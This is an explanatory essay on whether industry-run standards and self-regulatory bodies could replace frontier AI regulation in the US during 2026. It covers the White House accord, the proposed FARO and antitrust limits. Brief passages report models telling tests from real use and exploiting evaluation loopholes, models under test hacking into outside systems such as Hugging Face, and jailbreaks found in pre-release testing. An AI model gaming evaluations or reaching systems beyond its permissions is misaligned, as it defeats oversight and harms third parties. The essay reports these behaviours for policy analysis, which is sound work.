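# Can industry-written security standards take the place of frontier AI regulation?

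## What industry standards are, and two ways they can displace regulation

An industry-written standard is a rule drafted by the firms it governs or by a body they control. Stockbrokers, electric utilities and payment card networks have worked under such rules for decades. In 2026 the idea reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Those companies already write their own safety and security rules, and they and the US government spent much of the year debating whether such rules, run by an industry body, could replace regulation.

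An industry standard is defined by who writes it, so a government can enforce one. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is an example. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), the law requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each company writes its own framework, so the standard California enforces is written by industry.

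### From company policy to direct regulation

Arrangements for governing an industry differ mostly in how hard it is for a firm to get out of a rule it no longer likes. A firm's own policy is the loosest. Google, for example, can rewrite Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework without asking anybody. Under a shared code, several firms make the same promises, as 20 AI companies did when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment but no fine. The Washington think tank CSIS compares nine frontier AI frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the Seoul text is one of the two with the lightest touch.

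A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which American video-game publishers set up in 1994, assigns age ratings and can fine a publisher that hides content from the raters. The card networks' data security standard, PCI DSS, is similar, except that the networks impose it mainly on merchants and processors.

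Supervised self-regulation adds a government agency that must approve the self-regulatory organization's rules and can overturn its decisions. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a body of this kind for frontier AI. The paper cites as models FINRA, which polices US securities dealers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. It also lists the American Medical Association, which is a poor fit because state boards, not the association, license and discipline doctors. Under direct regulation, the government both writes and enforces the rules, as when the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a new drug may go on sale.

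### Two meanings of "preempt"

In this debate, "preempt" has two meanings. One is heading off regulation by persuading lawmakers not to act because the industry appears to be handling the problem. Lawmakers keep their legal power to regulate. The other is legal preemption, in which a higher law displaces a lower one, as when a federal statute voids state rules on the same subject.

Video-game publishers headed off regulation in 1994 without any legal preemption. Senators had held hearings on violent games and introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission, but the bill died after the publishers set up their own ratings board. Congress and the states kept their power to regulate games, and in the following decade several states restricted sales of violent games to minors, until courts struck those laws down on free-speech grounds.

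Legal preemption without heading off nearly happened in 2025. Congress debated a 10-year moratorium on state AI legislation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act but dropped it, according to CSIS. The moratorium would have restricted state legislatures whether or not AI companies had any standards.

President Trump revived the idea in December 2025 with an executive order that directed his advisers to work with Congress on a federal framework that would preempt state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order could not preempt those laws itself because, as Zhang and colleagues note, that generally requires an act of Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption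 of state laws* (2026). But by December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills, one of them Trahan's, and none would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The two kinds of displacement differ in how soon lawmakers can respond to a failure. Lawmakers whom an industry has persuaded not to act can change their minds right away, but states under a preemptive federal statute have to wait for Congress. A single statute could also do both, by handing the subject to an industry body and voiding state rules. Much would then depend on the government's power to step in if the industry's rules or enforcement fell short.

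### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections it will then apply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

The core of the document is a conditional promise. Before a dangerous capability appears, the developer announces how it will test for it, what result will count as crossing a threshold, and what measures it will impose on a model that crosses. It then runs the tests at set intervals. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI applied this approach to biology in a model framework of July 2025, which Zhang and colleagues describe. A model crosses one of the framework's "red lines" if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful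 biological agents. Developers test for that ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A "yellow line" set below the red one serves as an early warning, and crossing it calls for extra protection and oversight. Crossing the red line can bring restrictions on further development or public release.

The steps that follow testing in a company's framework depend on the test results. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still release a model that exceeds the framework's threshold.

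Besides thresholds and tests, Google's list of what a framework needs includes cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, a plan for responding to critical incidents, and internal governance. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, so protecting them is the item closest to ordinary data security. CSIS found security measures in every framework it compared except the one Anthropic had proposed to legislators, and called the omission surprising.

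Security here means preventing theft of a model's weights and keeping the model out of systems it has no permission to access. Safety is broader and also covers harm a model may do in authorized use, such as when a paying customer coaxes it into helping with a cyberattack or when the model itself pursues something its developer never intended. Governments have shifted toward the narrower term. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar apparent shift in presidential orders, from aligning AI with human values to protecting AI from outside attack.

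This distinction limits the lessons from older industries. Card-data rules are security rules, so even an excellent record in card security would be weak evidence that a company can judge what its own model should refuse.

### Who makes the rules for frontier AI in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Each of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues described in December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. A few states, including California and New York, have their own laws. Five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release.

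The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may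 be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 widely. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Fable 5 as a limited version of Mythos 5, a model to which the company had tightly restricted access because of cybersecurity fears. On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. To be sure of complying, it switched both off for everyone.

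Each side gave its own account of the cause. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics, and the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts." If Anthropic understood the concern correctly, the dispute was over what customers might do with the model, not a break-in to the company's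 systems, and a standard limited to security in the narrow sense would not have covered it.

The Commerce Department had partly lifted the ban by June 27 (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*) and removed the rest on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview, limited at the government's request, and gave the government the names of the participating partners. Broad release waited for the administration's approval, which Axios reported on July 8.

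Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, regards this as licensing in practice. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued in August that the framework was voluntary "in name only" because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that the administration had still not released the framework. Outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other foreign governments.

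A writer at Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress, and that the order invoked no such power. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, and the administration treated export control as part of that authority. So even when a framework is formally voluntary, a company that declines it knows the government may use other powers. Conner infers from the timing that this knowledge influenced OpenAI, which is plausible, though he says the threat was implicit.

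In December, the White House's SI Force also set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The United States therefore has company policies and an occasional government veto on unpublished terms, but no industry body in between with power over its members.

### Four questions for any industry standard

The same four questions can test any standard, whether it governs card data, stockbrokers or AI models. The first is whether harm fell against a fair comparison. A drop in theft after a rule takes effect proves little if firms outside the rule saw the same drop, or if firms just reported less theft. The useful comparison is with similar firms that did not adopt the rule, or with the trend before it. This comparison is very hard to make for frontier AI. The US state bills that CSIS examined define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion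 in damage, and such events are too rare for anyone to measure a decline. The evidence has to come from smaller incidents and from how companies behave.

The next question is whether violations were found and punished. A short list of penalties can mean that firms behaved well or that nobody checked. An independent audit, done by a party the firm does not control, is better evidence than the firm's own word, especially if the public can read the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier federal agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models provided no public transparency about the testing. Outsiders cannot tell from such agreements whether a company ever fell short.

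Rules count as tightened after a failure only if a change made them harder to satisfy and can be traced to that particular failure. A new version number is not evidence of this, because standards bodies issue new editions routinely. Owners of a standard can also loosen it after a failure, and those changes should be recorded too.

The last question is what lawmakers did or dropped. They may have let a whole bill die or removed a clause from a bill that passed. In New York, a requirement for third-party evaluation met fierce opposition and was left out of the state's frontier AI law as signed. California's legislature added a similar requirement to Senate Bill 53 in July 2025 and removed it before enactment. Cost and ordinary lobbying also lead lawmakers to drop such clauses, so crediting or blaming an industry standard requires some evidence that lawmakers relied on it when they dropped the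 clause.

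## The case for standards written and run by the industry

President Trump holds the simplest version of this position, that AI companies should police themselves. He told reporters so on September 29, 2026, the day he and six companies signed a safety accord, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Others defend parts of the idea, but their arguments do not all lead to the same institution. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body mostly funded by the industry. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants private standards because he distrusts any regulator the president controls.

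### Knowledge, speed and politics

Developers know the most about their models because they trained them and can watch them in use. Trump said it would be hard for an outsider to "get into these models," as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that companies built safety procedures before any law required them. Google DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive use since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras.

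Gadinis concludes that regulation follows company practice and argues that the EU's AI Act copied that practice "almost intact." That is an overstatement, since the Act's rules for high-risk systems extend older European product-safety law. California's Senate Bill 53, which enforces frameworks that companies write themselves, fits his claim better. His examples show that a government can do some of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The institute needed skilled staff and OpenAI's permission, and a law could grant that permission.

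Few agencies can match AI companies' salaries. Hassabis wrote in July that a testing body should get most of its funding from industry so it can attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But industry funding does not require industry control. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's review work, and the agency still decides which drugs to approve.

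The argument from speed is stronger. Hassabis called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Congress has been neither fast nor adaptable on AI. A House task force published its principles for AI legislation in December 2024, and by September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson was saying that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" those principles, Duball reported. The accord, by contrast, came 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

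A statute can also lock in the wrong test. Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. An industry body could replace the test at its next meeting. It could also loosen the test just as quickly, for example when a member's new model is about to fail, and outsiders would have little time to object.

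Gadinis worries mainly about political control of regulators. In his account, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, and the Treasury wants a FINRA for AI. Gadinis objects that each plan would give power to an official the president could fire at will. The export-control order that took Anthropic's two models offline in June shows why a developer might fear such an official.

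Private standards would remove only some of that danger. A company that met every industry standard would still be subject to export controls, and the administration can put pressure on a voluntary scheme too. For this reason Gadinis does not want the companies to run the standards body either. His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international standards committee in London, which he describes as a club for its first 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. From 2001 its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The accountants wrote good rules without a government agency in charge, but they became independent only after the SEC withheld the recognition they wanted.

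Supporters also argue that self-interest gives AI companies a reason to prevent harm. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump said, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. This incentive protects customers, who can leave, better than it protects strangers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the platform could not have protected itself by choosing another chatbot. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions, and he wants legal liability and regulation instead.

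### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The September accord puts self-regulation into practice. Its text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence," using his preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft, which has agreed to let the government evaluate its models, did not.

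Each company committed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues what its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
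3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking responds to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed over the summer, in which models under test reached outside systems. The four layers resemble a large company's checks on its financial accounts. They leave out the core of a frontier safety framework, since the company names no capability threshold and does not promise to hold back a model that crosses one. They also do not include publishing the auditor's findings. The external audit is still better than a company's own word, provided that the auditor is free to report bad news.

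Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, doubts that the text secures this freedom, because it does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could then assess them, or a company could set the audit's scope too narrowly to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but her point holds for the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

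A signatory that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism. The committee of a company's own board, rather than an outside body, decides whether the company has complied. A company could still be sued over a broken promise. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A false public claim about safety audits might qualify. But Duball noted that Trump left out the commission when he listed the agencies that would catch bad actors, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

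The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies "will aim" to hold the board review by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and although companies sign up for speed, they took two months to agree on dates.

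The signatories disagree with some of the administration about what they signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the accord as finishing the job, while Amodei called it only "a start." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. The text supports the two executives' view, since it allows that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Congress can therefore treat the accord as a first draft of a statute or as a reason to delay one.

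The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the accord qualified support. Its analyst Juan Londoño sees a path toward a self-regulatory standard and calls the framework "in many ways a positive step," but says it leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). One is what happens to state law. Four days earlier, Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, had argued that any federal framework must be a single preemptive statute, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Companies that sign the accord must still obey California and New York law, and only Congress can change this. Even a supporter of self-regulation may thus want a federal law, if only to preempt state ones. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues for law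 to strengthen the accord, through binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Under the accord, each company uses its own controls and auditor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are separately planning a shared body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The plan grew out of Hassabis's July proposal for an organization modeled on FINRA, and OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on it. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they were going ahead without government oversight.

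Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The current plan was their second choice, so it would be wrong to read it simply as an attempt to escape government.

The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which would fill the gap that Desai found in the accord. But the companies hoped to launch the Authority between the end of 2026 and early 2027, while the accord's signatories must hire auditors by December 31. Some will probably choose their auditors before anyone can certify them, and the Authority will then have to approve or reject firms that its own founders already employ.

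Governance and funding remain the weak points. The working group had considered several well-known figures for chief executive, but the September reports described no enforcement powers. A body that can publish standards but cannot fine, suspend or expose a member would be closer to a trade association than to FINRA. Hassabis's essay implies that most of the money would come from industry. If three companies supply most of the budget, they could withhold it, so the Authority's independence would depend on safeguards such as fixed multi-year fees or directors from outside the industry.

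Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accused the dominant American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. A test that costs millions of dollars is a small expense for Google but could keep a smaller developer out of the market.

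### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Gomez's charge has a basis in American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint safety standard against its harm to competition. They are much harsher on rivals who agree to produce less, because customers then get fewer products at higher prices. A shared test for biological risk looks like a safety standard, but an agreement to train models more slowly looks like a limit on output, even if every party sincerely fears disaster.

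Good motives are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that an industry may not decide for itself that competition is unsafe. In 1982 the Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for the misuse of its boiler code. People connected with the dominant maker of low-water fuel cutoffs, which shut off a boiler that runs short of water, had used the code to label a rival's product unsafe. The second case should worry a standards authority more, because its staff would be judging the products of its funders' competitors.

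On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs have a difficult case if public statements are their only evidence, because executives who separately say that slowing down would be wise have not necessarily agreed to do it. A court will look for evidence of a shared commitment, and each meeting at which rivals discuss the pace of development could supply it.

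Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Altman's view is persuasive for testing methods, incident reports and auditor qualifications, which competitors in many industries standardize without special permission. The case for a waiver is persuasive for any agreement on the pace of development, where guidance would help less because the Justice Department can promise not to sue but cannot stop subscribers from suing.

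Federal supervision would offer firmer protection from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee them. When the AI companies' plan for federal oversight stalled, they lost a possible way to get the same protection.

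## The case for an industry body under government supervision

The plan for federal oversight that stalled in August followed four months of public proposals. The first came in April, when law student Mark Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that competition penalizes caution. A company that tests a model for longer releases it later, loses customers to faster rivals, and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. One company's promise cannot fix this, because its rivals need not match it. Thomas wanted Congress to bind all the leading developers through a self-regulatory organization whose rules a federal agency would approve. He thought the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major developer except xAI, could become that organization.

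### From an article to a stalled executive order

Google took up the idea in June under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization," or FARO, and its white paper links to Thomas's article. Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who often disagree, both called his plan thoughtful. David Sacks, who generally opposes anything that looks like licensing, also saw merit in it because he preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Thomas, by contrast, had proposed the same kind of body as a way to get binding regulation through Congress.

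Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. According to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would have let Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, help set the standards. It was unclear which tests the body would run, who would pay for it, or what exactly the SEC would do.

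The choice of the SEC also raised a legal problem, because its statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them covers only the securities industry. An executive order could not extend that power to AI developers, so compulsory membership would have needed an act of Congress. Congress has given similar powers to the agencies that supervise futures trading and the power grid, but each of those grants is also limited to one industry. Kahn is therefore wrong to write that no other federal agency has such explicit power.

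A draft order for a self-regulatory organization circulated inside the administration that summer but had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the proposed body as a public-private organization that would supervise the release of AI models. A month later Trump announced the voluntary accord, and Duball concluded that the country would "stick to a self-regulatory framework."

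On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton knows the FINRA model well, since he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. But his task force is meant to coordinate federal policy and consult companies and the public, and the company pledges it set dates for remain voluntary, as Stan reported. As of December 2026, no supervised body for frontier AI exists, and the administration has not announced a plan to create one.

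### Thomas's design, step by step

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) would make membership in the industry body compulsory for any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Thomas counts only a handful of models on the market that meet this threshold. It has the same weakness as California's threshold, so he wants the supervising agency to replace it eventually with a capability test. The agency would control the threshold because existing members would benefit from setting it in their own favor. It could also require a company to join if the company had clearly structured itself to escape the rules, but not if it had simply needed less computing.

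Thomas relies on the board to keep the body independent of both the industry and the president. *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, explains that since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove at will any officer who exercises executive power, so any supervising agency will follow the president's politics. Thomas argues that the president could not dismiss the board of a private nonprofit. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

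Independent governors, who have no material business relationship with a member company, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. In April, Thomas wanted a seat for every company, but in July he decided the developers should elect their governors jointly, so that no single firm could easily push rules that favor it.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate for each independent seat. The candidate would then need the votes of most industry governors and most sitting independent ones, and the agency could veto the choice. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and this procedure would probably produce them. But on a board with seven independent and five industry governors, three industry governors could block a candidate known for tough enforcement.

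Technical staff would draft the rules, with help from engineers on loan from the companies. The board would vote on each rule, and the agency would approve it or send it back. The agency could also request a rule, for example on testing whether models can attack power grids, and issue its own if the organization produced nothing adequate by the statutory deadline. Thomas expects the threat of this to be enough in most cases, since companies would rather write a rule themselves than have the agency write it. To stop a hostile agency from taking over the drafting, he wants Congress to limit the subjects on which the agency can edit rules, require public comment and stated reasons, and let courts review disputes.

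These checks would take away some of the speed that makes self-regulation attractive. In April Thomas wanted minor changes, such as new test benchmarks, to take effect at once, with the agency free to suspend them afterward. In July he wrote that constitutional limits on private rulemaking require the agency to approve every new rule. If a new benchmark counts as a rule, the organization would have to wait for the agency's approval before updating its tests.

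Enforcement would consist mostly of examinations. Examiners, working separately from the people who design the tests, would check a developer's practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before anyone used them, even if the only users were the developer's own staff. If a developer disputed a suspected violation, the two sides would first try to agree on a fix. An adjudicated decision could be appealed to the organization's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. The organization would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring, and the agency would handle violations that called for heavy fines or the suspension of a released model. Thomas's April version was harsher and would have let the organization itself suspend a model, fine its developer, or in extreme cases bar the company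 from operating.

A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body. The companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer would have much control over the budget. Congress would set a minimum and maximum for the levy as a share of computing spending. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a technical staff of 200 would cost $200 million, compared with FINRA's whole budget of $1.3 billion. But some of the largest suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop models, and Thomas does not say whether the levy would apply to computing they supply to themselves.

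Foreign developers would have to meet the rules without a vote on them. Cloud hosts and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, until the organization had certified the version they sell. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to control because their developers have no incentive to comply. The agency could test these models at public expense and keep a registry of the ones that passed. A business that deployed a registered model would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not removed the safeguards through further training. Thomas admits that a determined user could still reach a banned model and expects the rules to work better on businesses than on individuals.

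### Google's and Hassabis's versions

Google and Hassabis want the same kind of body, but they would start it differently and leave more of it open.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Those trained with 10^26 operations or more, until a capability test exists | The same number as a placeholder, until a capability test exists | Those that reach set scores on regularly updated benchmarks |
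| First step | A statute that makes membership and testing compulsory | Annual audits of whether a company follows its own safety framework | Voluntary review of models up to 30 days before release |
| Later step | Elected industry seats replace one seat per founding company | Audits of models against common standards | Passing the review becomes a condition of US deployment |
| Supervisor | An agency built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal oversight, by an agency he does not name |
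| Still undecided | What the safety tests contain and how high the levy is | The balance of the board, the penalties, and the date for auditing models | Who decides that the review works, and what happens to a model that fails before it is compulsory |

Google calls its first stage a "procedural" audit. The auditor checks whether a company did what its published framework promised, not whether the framework was strict enough, so a company with lenient thresholds could pass every year. Google treats these audits as a stopgap until common standards exist. They could begin quickly because established audit firms already do similar work.

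The terms of the audit favor the companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to findings before the auditor finalized the report, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. It makes sense to keep the details of a security flaw secret, since they would help an attacker, but it is much harder to justify keeping the overall verdict secret. Outsiders would need the verdicts to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, and the FARO could announce whether each company had passed without revealing how its defenses work.

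Hassabis would start by testing the models themselves for cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. He wants the body to update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write its own and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody can train a model specifically to pass them. Review would become compulsory once the body's method "is shown to be effective and robust," but he doesn't say who would decide that or by when. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who now runs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system.

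The state of the science supports Bengio. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, there is no settled way to assess frontier models. Developers' scores cluster near the top of old benchmarks, published results don't include their uncertainty, and a certificate goes out of date when the system changes. Under Hassabis's condition, poor measurement would keep the review voluntary, even though it is also a reason to worry about what companies release.

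Hassabis also goes further than Google in that the industry body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies. Such an agreement carries the greatest antitrust risk. Thomas would have Congress write an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Without one, the government itself would probably have to order the slowdown.

### Who should pay, and who should write the standard

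In the Council's article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy regard a FINRA-style body as a reasonable starting point. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI advisor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their main worry about the body's independence is industry funding, which they compare to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

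Their first condition is therefore to separate three functions, each with its own finances: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested," building the testing infrastructure, and evaluating the models. AI companies would not be allowed to pay for the specifications. They would instead fund shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Thomas's levy would probably fail this condition, because several computing suppliers are AI companies. The condition still looks affordable, because writing specifications costs far less than running large models through tests, and a foundation or a modest appropriation could cover it.

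The Council's proposal also calls for guaranteed access. Today a company decides whether outsiders may test a model, and they do so under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time, seeing only what the company lets them see. However, a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would become a prime target for foreign spies. Some of its findings would be national security secrets, which no FINRA examination has ever produced. Allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may also not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards, which is a problem for Google, since it hopes other governments will automatically recognize the FARO's approvals. After Trump formed the task force, Nguyen argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation could be effective,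 but that safety and public trust would still require collaboration with the government.

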